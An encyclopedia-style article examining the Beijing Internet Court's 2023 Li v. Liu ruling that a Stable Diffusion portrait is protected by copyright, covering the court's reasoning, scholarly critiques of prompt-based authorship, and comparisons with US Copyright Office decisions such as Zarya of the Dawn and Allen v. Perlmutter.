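# Reception and criticism of Li v. Liu, the Beijing Internet Court's ruling on copyright in an AI-generated image

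## What the Beijing Internet Court decided in Li v. Liu

*Li v. Liu* is a Chinese copyright case about a picture that a man made with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions. On 27 November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court, a first-instance court that opened in 2018 to hear disputes arising online, held that copyright law protects the picture and that the man who wrote the description is its author. Lawyers and scholars have argued since then over whether the judges required too little for authorship and whether other Chinese courts should follow the ruling. China's Supreme People's Court issued its first guidance on AI disputes in September 2026 but did not settle whether AI-generated content can have copyright.

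### The picture and the lawsuit

According to the Beijing Internet Court's *A Civil Judgment*, the English translation that the court itself released, the plaintiff, Li, made the picture on 24 February 2023. He wanted a close-up of a beautiful woman at dusk that would look like a photograph. He typed a prompt, the text that tells an image generator what the user wants, and a second, "negative" prompt for what he did not want. He also set the parameters, numerical settings such as the height of the image and how closely the program should follow the text. One of these, the seed, fixes the random starting point, which is why a user who keeps the same model, text and settings can produce the same picture again. Li changed his inputs three times after the first result and kept the fourth picture. (Translators at George Washington University, who set their English beside the Chinese in the Beijing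 Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023), at one point give 2 April as the date of creation. The Chinese sentence next to it has 24 February.)

Two days later Li posted the picture on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, under the title "Spring Breeze Brings Tenderness" and with the tag "AI illustration". On 2 March the defendant, Liu, published her poem "Love in March, in the Peach Blossoms" on Baijiahao, a content platform owned by the search company Baidu. Her account had about 46,000 followers. Li's portrait was the first of the poem's five illustrations. Xiaohongshu stamps a downloaded image with its own name and the user's number, and Liu's copy had neither mark. She could not say where she had found the picture or remember whether she had removed a watermark. The judges concluded that she had removed it.

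Li asked for a public apology and 5,000 yuan, about $700. Liu answered that she had found the picture through an internet search, that it was uncertain whether Li had any rights in it, and that the poem was the main content of her post, which had no commercial purpose. She also argued that AI pictures are cheap, and submitted an online listing offering more than 12,000 of them for 9.9 yuan. She said she was seriously ill and could not pay. Li had two lawyers, while the judgment lists none for Liu. The law firm CMS concludes in *Li v Liu, 27 November 2023* that Liu offered no substantive defence. That is a little harsh, since she did question Li's rights, but the judges had to work out most of the copyright question without much argument from the losing side.

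CMS gives 25 March 2023 as the filing date, but the judgment gives 25 May. *以“首善担当”回应“国之大者”*, a September 2026 account in the Supreme People's Court's newspaper, 人民法院报, also says the case was formally docketed in May. Both dates could be right if Li submitted his complaint in March and the court accepted it two months later. His evidence about Liu's account dates from 17 March, so he was certainly preparing the case by then. But CMS does not explain its date, and 25 May is better supported.

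The judges heard the case online on 24 August 2023. China Central Television broadcast the hearing, several platforms streamed it, and more than 170,000 people watched, according to the Global Times' *Chinese court declares AI-generated image protected by copyright* (2023). In November the court ordered Liu to post an apology on her Baijiahao account for at least 24 hours and to pay Li 500 yuan, plus a court fee of 50 yuan. Chinese law lets judges set damages between 500 yuan and 5 million yuan when they cannot calculate the loss, the infringer's gains or a licence fee, so Li received the statutory minimum.

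Either side could have appealed to the Beijing Intellectual Property Court within fifteen days. Neither did, and the judgment took effect, as the Beijing Internet Court confirmed in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of its AI cases. No higher court has therefore reviewed the judgment's reasoning.

### What Chinese law requires of a work

The first issue was copyrightability, or whether the picture is the kind of thing that copyright law protects. Article 3 of China's Copyright Law defines works as original intellectual achievements in literature, art or science that can be expressed in a certain form. The judges split this definition into four requirements, covering field, originality, form of expression and intellectual achievement. They dealt with field and form in one sentence, because the portrait looked no different from the photographs and paintings people usually see. The dispute was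 about whether the picture was original and whether it was an intellectual achievement.

The judges explained that a work is original if the author completed it independently and it reflects the author's personalized expression. The definition does not require novelty or artistic merit. Copyright protects the particular form given to an idea but not the idea itself, so anyone may make a portrait of a young woman at dusk. A claim like Li's has to concern this particular portrait, with its own lines, colours and composition.

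Article 11 of the law also restricts who can be an author. The author is the natural person who creates the work. A company or other organisation is the author if people create the work under its direction and to represent its will, and it takes responsibility for the work.

### The court's reasoning

The judges' path from these rules to Li's copyright has six steps.

1. The picture is an intellectual achievement. The judges read this phrase as requiring the intellectual input of a natural person. They found it in Li's "intellectual investment", their term for the thought and choice that he put into the picture between conceiving it and making his final selection. He had designed how the woman would appear, chosen the prompt words and their order, set parameters and picked the result that he wanted. The judges asked only for "some" investment of this kind. They added that Stable Diffusion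 had neither fetched an existing picture, as a search engine would, nor rearranged elements that its designer had preset.

2. The picture is original. The judges conceded that Li drew no lines and that the model basically did all the lines and colours. But he had worked on the woman and her presentation through the prompt, and on layout and composition through the parameters, which to them reflected his choice and arrangement. After seeing the first picture he went on adding words and changing settings, and this showed "aesthetic choice and personal judgment". They contrasted his picture with a "mechanical intellectual achievement", where anyone who follows a given formula gets the same result. In court, Li changed individual prompt words or parameters and got different pictures. The judges inferred that different people using the model would also produce different pictures.

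3. The AI is a tool and cannot be an author. Here the judges considered a comparison that could have sunk Li's claim. When a client commissions a painting and describes what it should show, the law normally regards the painter as the creator. They answered that a painter has a will of his own and brings his own judgment to the canvas, whereas present AI models have no free will and are not legal subjects. With no second person in the room, there was nobody for Li to compete with for authorship. Article 11 independently excludes the model, since it is neither a natural person nor an organisation.

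4. The model's designer is not the author either. The designer did invest thought, but in producing a "creation tool". He had no intention of making this picture, did not fix its content in advance and took no part in generating it. The licence for Stable Diffusion also disclaims any rights in what users generate.

5. Li is the author. He set up the model for his own purpose and made the final selection, and the picture came directly from his intellectual investment and reflected his personalized expression. The judges attached a duty to this: good faith and the public's right to know require a user like Li to mark prominently which AI technology or model he used. His "AI illustration" tag was enough.

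6. Protection encourages creation. The judges described technological progress as a gradual outsourcing of human work to machines. A smartphone asks much less of a photographer than a brush asks of a painter, they reasoned, and the law still protects a smartphone photograph that reflects the photographer's original intellectual investment. They called the encouragement of creation the core purpose of copyright, and concluded that the law should encourage people to create with the newest tools.

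The ruling depends mostly on the second step, which also drew most of the later criticism. The courtroom test showed that Li's inputs affected the output, but it could not show how much of the finished portrait he had decided. The judges also presumed that Li had completed the picture independently unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Liu produced none. Their conclusion is narrower than it can sound, because they wrote that whether an AI picture reflects its user's personalized expression depends on the specific situation, and that more distinctive and detailed instructions make a stronger case.

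It is harder to tell from the judgment how much the sixth step influenced the decision, because there it reads as support for a conclusion the judges had already reached. The presiding judge, Zhu Ge, gave it more prominence in a lecture the following year. Zhu said that if no content made with AI models could count as a work, "this would deal a blow to the industry", and that the panel had considered the effect on emerging industries, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why a Chinese court’s landmark decision recognising the copyright* (2024). In 2026 Zhu gave 人民法院报 a more doctrinal account, in which human intellectual investment and individual choice are the legal foundation for protecting AI-generated content.

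After deciding that the picture was a work and Li was its author, the court readily found infringement. Posting the picture violated Li's right to make it available online, and removing the watermark violated his right of authorship, which in Chinese law includes the right to sign a work. The platform had assigned the number in the watermark, but the number identified Li, and he told the court that he had chosen it as his signature.

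### Two earlier rulings on machine-made text

Chinese courts had twice before considered copyright in computer-generated text. The Beijing Internet Court itself heard one of these cases, *Feilin v. Baidu*. A law firm (called "Beijing Film Law Firm" in the English text of the court's *Civil Judgment*) published a data report about court cases in the Beijing film industry on the messaging platform WeChat on 9 September 2018, and the article appeared on Baijiahao the next day, according to China Daily's *Copyright concerning computer-generated content put to test* (2019). The firm had used legal research software from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, and Baidu argued that such a report could not have copyright, as the law firm HLK explains.

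On 25 April 2019 the court held that a work must still be created by a natural person. According to an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, it therefore refused to protect the report that the software generated automatically, even though the report had some originality. Some summaries misstate this reason, including *Beijing Internet Court Grants Copyright to AI-Generated Image for the First Time*, a blog post from the software's publisher, Wolters Kluwer, which attributes the refusal to a lack of originality.

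*Tencent v. Yingxun* seemed to reach the opposite result. Dreamwriter, a writing program that the technology company Tencent developed in 2015, produced an article about the Shanghai stock market on 20 August 2018, and another company copied it onto its website. The Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen ordered that company to pay 1,500 yuan, according to China Daily's *Copyright law covers writing by AI programs, rules court*. The judges pointed out that Tencent's staff had put in data, set the conditions that triggered the writing and selected templates and styles. In the judges' view, these choices were directly connected to the article's specific expression. The judgment is from 24 December 2019, as WIPO's *Tencent Company v Yingxun Company* (2023) shows, though many sources date it to 2020, when the press reported it.

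The two cases differ less than they seem to. Lee (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Cases in China*, argued that both courts recognised copyright in text that people had written with the help of AI, and treated that text as the work of an organisation. On that reading, the Beijing court protected the law firm's own article but not the software's raw output.

As in the Shenzhen ruling, the judges in *Li v. Liu* listed the user's choices and traced their effect on the result. Hogan Lovells noted that the judges did not expressly reject their court's 2019 holding in *Feilin*. They asked whether the creation contained a person's original intellectual achievement, whereas the court in *Feilin* had asked whether a natural person completed the creation. The newer test is easier to meet when a machine has done the drawing.

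### The first press reports

News of the judgment appeared in English within three days. On 30 November, the trade publication CIPToday reported the infringement finding, the apology and the 500 yuan in *BIC rules on copyright dispute over AI-generated image* (2023). China Daily ran a longer report the same day, Liang's *Virtual victory* (2023), which accurately described Li's adjustments and the smartphone comparison. It also quoted a Shanghai lawyer, Li Zhenwu, who warned that the ruling does not cover every AI picture, especially not one made from a few vague, common keywords. That is a fair reading of the second step. The report's one clear factual error is dating Liu's use of the picture to February.

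The most common error was calling the ruling the first of its kind in China. Liang wrote that the case was believed to be the first, and the South China Morning Post's *Beijing court’s ruling that AI-generated content can be covered by copyright* quoted the Hong Kong law professor Angela Zhang calling it the first Chinese decision on copyright infringement of AI-generated content. *Tencent v. Yingxun* was such a decision nearly four years earlier, and China Daily itself had covered it. Sixth Tone's headline, *In a First, Beijing Court Grants Copyright to AI-Assisted Artwork*, is safer because it limits the claim to artwork.

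Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, was imprecise about the third step when it reported that a machine cannot be the author because it has no free will. The judges used free will to distinguish Stable Diffusion from a commissioned painter, but the model cannot be an author because Article 11's list of possible authors excludes it.

Several outlets also compared the ruling with recent decisions in the United States. The South China Morning Post mentioned the computer scientist Stephen Thaler's failed attempt to have an AI system recognised as an author, a claim the Beijing judges would also have refused.

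Reporters were least reliable on what the ruling meant for other cases. DailyAI's *Beijing court rules that AI art is protected by copyright* (2023) said the ruling had set a precedent, and Zhang expected "strong precedential influence" even from what she called a relatively low-tier court. Dong Wentao, a Shanghai copyright lawyer, more cautiously told Sixth Tone that *Li v. Liu* was not a model case but that judges could refer to it in similar disputes.

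## The dispute over whether prompting makes a person the author

Scholars who write about the ruling disagree about which view is more common among them. Lin (2025), in *Protecting AI-Generated Images as Works of Fine Art in China*, described academic opinion as generally opposed to copyright in AI output. Cao Bo (2026), in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径*, thought supporters in China seemed to be gaining the upper hand. They may differ because Lin relied mostly on American and European writing and Cao on Chinese judgments and scholarship.

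The arguments concern four premises of the judgment: that Li's prompts and settings expressed something of his own, that the AI was a tool like a camera, that his adjustments showed personal judgment, and that protection encourages creation. The strength of the first three depends a good deal on what Li typed.

### What Li typed and what the model decided

Li started from other people's materials. According to the Beijing Internet Court, he downloaded a ready-made Stable Diffusion package, a base model called AsiaFacemix and a small add-on model called "hanfugirl", named after a traditional style of Chinese dress. He told the court that users choose among tens of thousands of free models according to their taste. The judges did not mention his choice of models when they listed his intellectual investment.

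Li's negative prompt was much longer than his positive one. By Lin's count it had 120 terms, and Li had copied all but the first from an internet forum. The part he wrote excluded drawings, cartoons and computer graphics. He set the program to refine the picture in 33 steps, set the height to 768 pixels, and chose a value of 9 for how closely the picture should follow the text. The table lists his main instructions and what they left open.

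| Feature | What Li entered | What the model had to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Face | "highly detailed symmetrical attractive face", "perfect skin", "dreamy black eyes" | The shape of the eyes, nose and mouth |
| Hair | "reddish-brown plaits" | How many plaits, how thick, and how they fall |
| Pose and framing | Height of 768; later "cool pose" and "viewing at camera" | The position of the head, shoulders and arms |
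| Light | "golden hour", "lens flare", "beautiful dynamic lighting" | Where light and shadow fall |
| Background | "in locations" | Everything in it |
| Photographic look | "film grain", "soft focus", names of a film and a lens | The colour and texture of each area |

Some of the prompt's words were ambiguous. Li typed "uniform" between the plaits and "long legs", so he probably meant clothing, but the Chinese version in the judgment translates it as "even". The image also did not show the long legs he asked for. Zhu Ge, the presiding judge, told the newspaper 海峡都市报 in December 2023 that Li had designed the woman as a half-length figure facing the camera. Zhu saw Li's intellectual input in that design and in the woman's skin and hair colour.

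The framing probably does go back to Li. He told the court that an aspect ratio of 3:2 tends to give a half-length figure, and a height of 768 makes exactly that ratio with Stable Diffusion's usual width of 512. (The judgment does not give the width.)

Li made three changes. He first set the weight of the add-on model to 0.75, then lowered the seed by one, from 2692150200 to 2692150199. Finally, he added nine terms, including "shy", "cool pose", "viewing at camera" and "best quality", and got the picture that Liu later used. (Lin lists ten terms, but the judgment lists nine.) The judges printed the picture that followed each change but did not describe how the pictures differed.

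The difficulty of predicting what a change will do matters most for the seed. Neighbouring seeds give unrelated starting points, so changing the seed by one can rearrange the whole image. Li could judge the result only after seeing it.

### Whether a prompt is expression or only an idea

Critics object that prompts like Li's convey the idea of a picture, while the model supplies the visible form that copyright protects. Lin argues that a work of fine art consists of lines, colours or similar elements, and that one verbal description fits many arrangements of them. In Lin's view, the instructions should make the appearance of the result reasonably certain, but the user need not foresee every detail, just as a photographer need not when leaving a camera in the wild for passing animals to trigger. Lin finds Li's instructions "too short and too abstract" to meet this standard. Most of them only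 told the model what to leave out.

Lin supports the argument with cases about literary works. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that copyright could protect Pippi Longstocking separately from the novels about her, because Astrid Lindgren had given her an unmistakable combination of looks, abilities and habits. In 2003 the Yunnan High People's Court refused to protect the title of a Chinese play, "Five Golden Flowers", because so few words could not show originality. These cases support the argument less than they seem to, because they concern how much an author must write before copyright protects the text, or a character in it, and Li claimed no copyright in his prompt.

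The same distinction limits the relevance of a 2025 ruling by Shanghai's Huangpu District People's Court. TechNode's *AI prompts found not copyrightable in a court case in China* (2025) reported that the court treated prompts as abstract ideas and instructions. The plaintiff claimed copyright in the prompts themselves, according to Barry Sookman's *Copyright in AI Prompts* (2026). The ruling still raises a problem for *Li v. Liu*, because if a prompt contains only ideas, it is hard to see how it can be the source of a picture's original expression.

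Defenders answer that a choice made in words can carry over into another medium. Jiang Ge (2024) argued in *论人工智能生成内容的可版权性* that the content of a written prompt can take form in visual art. Li Yang and Xing Hetong (2024) argued in *论人工智能生成内容在著作权法中的定性* that originality lies in the user's selection and arrangement of prompts, and that randomness does not rule out copyright. They would judge originality from the finished picture, as with a photograph, and treat the prompts only as supporting evidence.

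A finished picture can be distinctive without the user having made it so. Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2025), in *论著作权法中作品独创性的判断方法*, called difference in the result a working assumption that makes legal reasoning more efficient but does not necessarily indicate originality. They would first classify a work by how its maker produced it, then ask whether the usual process for such works leaves room for choice, and only then ask whether this person's acts and intentions tie the person to the work. When the plaintiff, Li, lowered the seed number by one, he got a different picture without any new idea about what it should look like, so his courtroom demonstration proves little about personal expression.

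On the facts of Li's case, the objection defeats the premise. "Reddish-brown plaits" is an idea in copyright law's sense, since many illustrators could draw them without copying one another, and the half-length framing is one of the most common in portraiture. But the objection does not apply to every AI picture, because a user who gave the model a sketch or corrected the line of a shoulder would supply something much closer to visible form.

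### The camera and the commissioned painter

The comparison with photography has support in Chinese case law. Lin discusses *Gao v. Youku*, in which the plaintiffs sent up a balloon carrying a camera that filmed on a preset program. The trial court held that frames from the film were not original, because the camera had recorded them automatically. In 2020 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, which would have heard an appeal in *Li v. Liu*, disagreed because the plaintiffs had chosen the time and place, set the camera's parameters, and selected and edited the frames. Zhou Bo, a judge of the Supreme People's Court, cited the case that year at a World Intellectual Property Organization meeting to illustrate China's position on copyright and AI.

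This is a problem for critics who rely on unpredictability. *驳人工智能"创作工具说"* (2024), whose title means "Against the 'creation tool' theory of AI", denies that AI is a tool in the copyright sense because neither its designer nor its user can predict the output. The balloon's owners could not predict their output either. Stephens (2025), in *Copyright Litigation in China*, hoped that random variation would not disqualify an artist and regarded the degree of control as the key factor, which seems a better test than predictability.

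The question is also harder for Li. A camera records whatever is in front of the lens, and a photographer controls that by going somewhere and pointing the camera, or at least by choosing where to launch the balloon. The model generated the particular face and the whole background in Li's picture, and Li first saw them when the picture appeared.

Lin describes programs like Stable Diffusion as partially generative tools, a category from the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg. The developers decide how the program forms a picture, and the user decides what it should show. Neither has a complete plan for the work, and they never discuss one. If creation requires such a plan, the portrait may have no author.

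The judges did not deal with that possibility when they distinguished Li from a client who commissions a painting. Their point that the model lacks free will rules out the model as an author, but it does not make the client one, because a client without a painter has only a description of a picture.

Wang Xiao (2024), in *AI生成内容场景下自然人作者身份认定的对应关系理论*, also criticised theories that start from free will for not properly accounting for what objects and chance contribute. Chinese regulations define creation as intellectual activity that directly produces a work. Wang would test directness by looking for a one-to-one correspondence between what a person does and what results. Wang argues that randomness need not break that correspondence, but that users of AI are still not authors in principle. The exception is a person who makes a collage of AI output, who has copyright only in what reflects the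 arrangement.

A scholar can reject the tool comparison and still support copyright in AI output. Feng Xiaoqing and Li Ke (2024) held in *人工智能生成内容在著作权法中的定位* that AI takes part in producing the expression alongside the user, but they still considered the output copyrightable. Before the ruling, Ding Wenjie (2023) had proposed in *通用人工智能视野下著作权法的逻辑回归* replacing the tool theory with a test of who made the main contribution to the original expression. The plaintiff, Li, would struggle to meet that test, because the judges conceded that the model basically did the lines and colours.

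The camera comparison shows that a machine can do a great deal without displacing the human author, a point Jiang also draws from the history of photography. But it cannot show that a particular user did what a photographer does. The judges tried to make up for this by ruling out everyone else as the author, and the painter objection defeats that step.

### Adjustment, selection and effort

The judges' best evidence that Li exercised personal judgment was that Li kept working after the first picture. Critics reply that persistence is only labour. *驳人工智能"创作工具说"* treats repeated prompting, in most cases, as ordinary human input that copyright does not protect. Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2026) add in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* that elaborate instructions do not necessarily establish originality.

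This objection applies only partly to the judgment. Li did call his settings the result of his intellectual labour, and he cited the cost of learning the software in support of his damages claim. The phrase "intellectual investment" also somewhat suggests labour. But on originality the judges relied on what his changes showed about his taste, and three changes would not be much labour anyway. The objection is most useful as a warning to later courts not to count prompts.

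The complaint that Li merely chose among finished pictures is harder to answer. Changing the seed produced another random result, and changing the weight altered how strongly somebody else's add-on affected the image. Only the nine added terms described what Li wanted to see, and some of those, such as "masterpiece" and "best quality", refer to nothing in particular.

*Gao v. Youku* partly supports Li here, because the appeal court counted the selection of frames towards originality. Lin reads the decision as treating the freedom to try again until satisfied as a form of control. But the balloon's owners had also edited their frames, and the court relied on all their choices together. Selection alone is closer to shopping, since someone who turns down three prints and buys the fourth has shown taste but hasn't created anything.

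Lin would reach the court's result on different grounds. China's implementing regulations define works of fine art as two- or three-dimensional works, made of lines, colours or other media, "which impart aesthetic effect". Lin reads this as a special rule that makes aesthetic effect enough for originality, so fine art in practice has a "zero-originality threshold". Lin relies on the example of Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal that critics dismissed as vulgar in 1917 and later accepted as sculpture.

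A person must still have created the picture, and in Lin's view creation begins only when the user refines the AI's first output. Lin compares this to the work of Jackson Pollock, who could not foresee where each drip of paint would land but could decide which effects to keep. Users would have to document their refinements, and too many refinements could count against them, as a sign that they could not control the program and were relying on luck.

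Li would probably qualify on these terms, since he refined the output and gave the court a video reproducing the steps. Lin's proposal also focuses on the revisions, which support Li's case better than the first prompt does. But Lin's reading of the regulations is doubtful, because they are subordinate to the Copyright Law, which requires every work to be original. The judges in *Li v. Liu* first found the portrait original and only then turned to the definition of fine art, to decide what type of work it was. The Pollock comparison also favors Li too much, since a new seed reveals nothing about the person who typed it, while Pollock's drips record the movements of his own arm.

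The objection about selection narrows the ruling but does not defeat its premise. Revising a picture after seeing an earlier version can show judgment if the user can explain what looked wrong and what the change was meant to do. The judges recorded no such explanation from Li. Stephens reports that a court in Jiangsu later demanded evidence of deliberate choices about visible elements.

### Whether protection encourages creation

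Zhu's public defence of the ruling relied heavily on policy. In the lecture where she warned of a blow to the industry, she repeated the judgment's argument about encouraging creation and hoped that the decision could serve as a reference in later disputes, according to *Why a Chinese court's landmark decision recognising the copyright*. Hogan Lovells went further and attributed the court's change of approach since *Feilin* to the aim of encouraging creativity. If that is right, policy helped the judges reach their conclusion rather than just confirming one they had reached on other grounds.

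Wang Qin (2024), in *人工智能生成内容著作权问题研究*, supported protection for similar reasons, arguing that it fits the theory that labour creates property and that it rewards people for working with AI. But Wang was wary of the administrative cost and suggested that China could refuse to register copyright in AI output or set a threshold for registration.

The opposing view is that people will make these pictures anyway. Ding argued that where AI makes the main contribution, the law need not add incentives if existing ones already sustain the output. Wan Yong and Li Yalan similarly argued in their 2026 article that encouraging creation does not mean supplying motives for it, and that copyright law only has to let the AI industry operate normally. They argued that extra rewards would favour this industry over others without justification and discourage people who create in traditional ways.

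The evidence in *Li v. Liu* fits the critics' argument better than the judges'. Besides the listing of 12,000 pictures, Liu submitted one that offered nearly 20,000 AI pictures of people for 4.99 yuan. People selling at that price seem to need no further encouragement to produce. Li was a lawyer who made AI art on the side, and after winning he declined the 500 yuan because he was not seeking money, according to Authors Alliance's *China's Controversial Court Rulings on AI Output*. One case cannot settle what motivates users in general, and more ambitious projects may need investment that copyright would help to secure. But Article 3 requires originality whatever the benefit to industry, so the policy argument for encouraging production cannot be an independent reason for protection.

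Critics also predict harm. Authors Alliance reports that some Chinese scholars fear copyright in wholly AI-generated images will lead to a glut of them and further marginalize human authors. It also expects people to stockpile rights. Cao argued that protection would distort the incentives to produce new knowledge and reduce the material that later creators can use freely. Cao would instead protect compilations that people make by selecting and arranging AI output, subject to a statutory licence that lets others use them without asking permission.

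Several defenders think the fear is exaggerated. Li Yang and Tu Teng (2024), in *论人工智能生成内容的可版权性标准*, expected no proliferation of rights, because the exclusive rights in such works would be extremely narrow. Jiang pointed out that copyright does not stop anyone from independently creating a similar picture, and that courts can adjust the remedies for infringement. So far there has been no flood of judgments. In 2025, Authors Alliance discussed five Chinese decisions since 2019, but China has no single database for finding others, and claims that never reach a court are harder to count.

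On present evidence, the prediction of mass claims is a reason to keep the rights narrow rather than refuse them. But Jiang's point about remedies has a limit, because even the statutory minimum that Li received is more than twelve times the 40 yuan that a stock-picture site in Liu's evidence charged for a single image.

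## How the ruling differs from the position in the United States

Chinese and American law agree that a machine cannot be an author. But the Beijing Internet Court and the U.S. Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights, reached opposite conclusions on whether a person can be the author of what a machine generated from prompts. Comparisons of the two countries often merge these questions. Copyright in the United States does not depend on registration, but American owners generally have to apply for registration before they can sue, so the Office often considers such questions before any judge does.

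### Whether a machine can be an author

Stephen Thaler applied to register an image and named his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as its sole author. The US Copyright Office refused under the human authorship requirement, the American rule that only material created by a human can have copyright. Thaler lost in a federal trial court in 2023 and again in March 2025 in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the case. This leaves the appeals court's ruling in place but does not mean the Supreme Court endorsed its reasoning.

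According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the appeal judges relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children. These provisions make little sense for a machine, and the judges concluded that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being".

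The Beijing judges also based their answer on a statute, Article 11 of China's Copyright Law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Diverging International Approaches to the Copyrightability and Authorship of AI-created Works* (2024) rightly notes that the two countries agree to this extent. *Thaler v. Perlmutter* is weak evidence of how an American court would treat Li, because the trial judge found that Thaler, by his own account, "played no role" in generating the image, whereas Li claimed the portrait as his own work.

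### *Zarya of the Dawn*

The closer comparison is the case of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. Kristina Kashtanova wrote the text and used Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to make the pictures. The Copyright Office registered the book and then learned from press accounts how Kashtanova had made it. In October 2022 it warned that it would cancel the registration unless Kashtanova could show human authorship, according to Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright*. Kashtanova's lawyer argued that Midjourney was merely a tool and, alternatively, that the book deserved protection as a compilation of text and images.

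On 21 February 2023 the Office decided to replace the registration with one that covered the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the text and pictures. The new registration did not cover the pictures, although Kashtanova had entered "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts" to get them. The Office accepted that Kashtanova's own edits to individual pictures could count as human authorship.

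Midjourney starts from random visual noise and refines it in response to the prompt. Miller Nash's *Another Stumble for AI in the Copyright Office* quotes a passage in which the US Copyright Office called this process unpredictable. The Office found too much distance between what users ask for and what they get for users to be the "master mind" behind the image. The argument about distance is stronger, and the Office has since stopped treating unpredictability as decisive.

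### The Copyright Office's test of human control

The U.S. Copyright Office states its position most fully in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), which followed a public consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments. When the Office announced the report on 29 January 2025, it said that AI output can be protected by copyright only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive ...".

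A user can meet this test by giving the system their own work, if that work remains visible in the result. Kashtanova did so with a hand-drawn mask surrounded by roses, which an AI system turned into a realistic picture. The Office registered what was still recognisable from the drawing, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems. A user can also arrange AI material creatively or edit it by hand. Some programs let users regenerate only a selected part of a picture, and the Office thinks this can give them enough control over individual elements.

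Prompts alone do not meet the test with the technology generally available in early 2025. To illustrate this, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for an image of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt did not specify the cat's colouring or pose, its expression, or the human hand that appeared holding the newspaper. It did request highly detailed wood, which the image lacked. The same prompt later produced a very different cat. The Office compared revising a prompt to rolling the dice again, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. It also gave no weight to time and effort, which are not grounds for copyright under American law.

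The Office did not object to randomness as such. Like Lin, it accepted that a wildlife photograph taken by an unattended camera can have copyright, because the photographer chose the angle, location and exposure. But it rejected the comparison between AI users and Pollock, which Lin uses in the users' favour, because Pollock himself controlled such things as the colours and the number of layers.

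The Beijing Internet Court and the US Copyright Office differ most sharply in how they treated the comparison with a commissioned artist. American courts do not treat clients as authors merely because they gave detailed directions. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, the plaintiff was the author of a map compilation that a printer had prepared, but only because he had specified it so closely that the printer had nothing of substance to add. The Office considered whether users leave AI systems as little to add, and concluded that they do not. The Beijing court relied instead on the model's lack of free will. Under the American analysis, that lack does not help the user, because if the user did not determine the expression and the machine cannot be an author, the picture has no author and therefore no copyright.

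The U.S. Copyright Office described *Li v. Liu* briefly and without criticism in a survey of other countries. It correctly reported that the judges required human authorship, and added that the ruling is not a precedent but may inform Chinese practice. It was less careful about the facts. It wrote that Li had selected "over 150 prompts", which can only be a count of individual terms. (The Office also presented a proposal by Chinese scholars as a preliminary draft of China's AI law.)

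The report also takes the opposite view on incentives. Some respondents to the consultation argued, as the Beijing judges did, that protection would encourage people to create more works, but the Office concluded that nobody had made the case for giving AI-generated content additional protection.

### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

*Allen v. Perlmutter* could test the Office's view of prompts, which is not a court ruling. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art prize at a state fair in Colorado. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney produced four images each time, for a total of roughly 2,500. He chose one, generated variations of it and picked a favourite, which he retouched in Photoshop and enlarged with other software.

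Allen applied for registration in September 2022 without mentioning AI, but the examiner had learned from news coverage that he used it. The Office offered to consider registering Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the image Midjourney had generated. He declined, lost two requests for reconsideration, and sued in federal court in Colorado in 2024. On 25 August 2025 he asked for judgment in his favour, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, and the law professor Edward Lee filed a supporting brief nine days later.

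Allen compares his use of Midjourney to using a camera, saying that he chose the scene, its elements and its tone, and refined the idea more than 600 times. He also argues that luck should not prevent him from holding copyright, because artists may adopt accidents as their own. He cites *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts*, a 1951 appeal ruling in which the judges reasoned that an engraver whose hand slips at a clap of thunder could still copyright the result.

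The U.S. Copyright Office answered in January 2026 that an engraver whose hand slips still makes the mark himself, while Midjourney produced the image that Allen wants to adopt. On the comparison with a camera, it relied on the Supreme Court's 1884 decision in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, where the photographer had posed the sitter and arranged the costume, light and shade. The Office sees nothing comparable in Allen's prompts. It also cited Midjourney's user guide, which warns that asking for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake. Its best point is that nothing in the record suggests that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th, and at each stage he could only take an image or try again.

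Allen's argument about accidents fails for that reason, but the Office's reply depends on the older version of Midjourney that he used. The Office says the case does not concern models released since early 2025 that let users revise an image step by step in ordinary language. A user of those models could have a much better claim, because each instruction can change one feature and leave the rest unchanged.

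The parties in *Allen v. Perlmutter* finished briefing by mid-2026, and no decision appears to have become public since. Law360's running list of coverage of the case has nothing after the Office's January brief. A ruling might not settle much. The judge has to interpret the Copyright Act independently but would normally defer to the Office's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. The Office argues that even if Allen wins, the judge could only order it to reconsider the application. Allen refused to disclose his prompts, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick, so the court cannot check how closely the image follows them. Li, by contrast, disclosed his prompts and settings.

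### Li's picture under the American test

Li's fuller evidence makes it possible to apply the Office's test to his portrait.

1. **A human claimant.** Li claims authorship for himself, so he avoids the problem that defeated Thaler.

2. **His own work in the output.** Unlike Kashtanova with the mask, Li supplied no drawing or photograph that remains visible in the portrait.

3. **The prompt.** Li's words left the face and background largely to the model, much as the Office's prompt left the cat's colouring and pose to Gemini. The half-length framing, though probably Li's choice, is unlikely to be enough.

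4. **The revisions.** Changing the seed fits the Office's comparison with dice almost literally. The last revision fits it less well, because Li kept the seed and changed only the words. Users who do this often keep part of the earlier composition, so Li may have had more control at that point than Allen ever did. But "shy" and "cool pose" still left the model to work out the expression and the pose.

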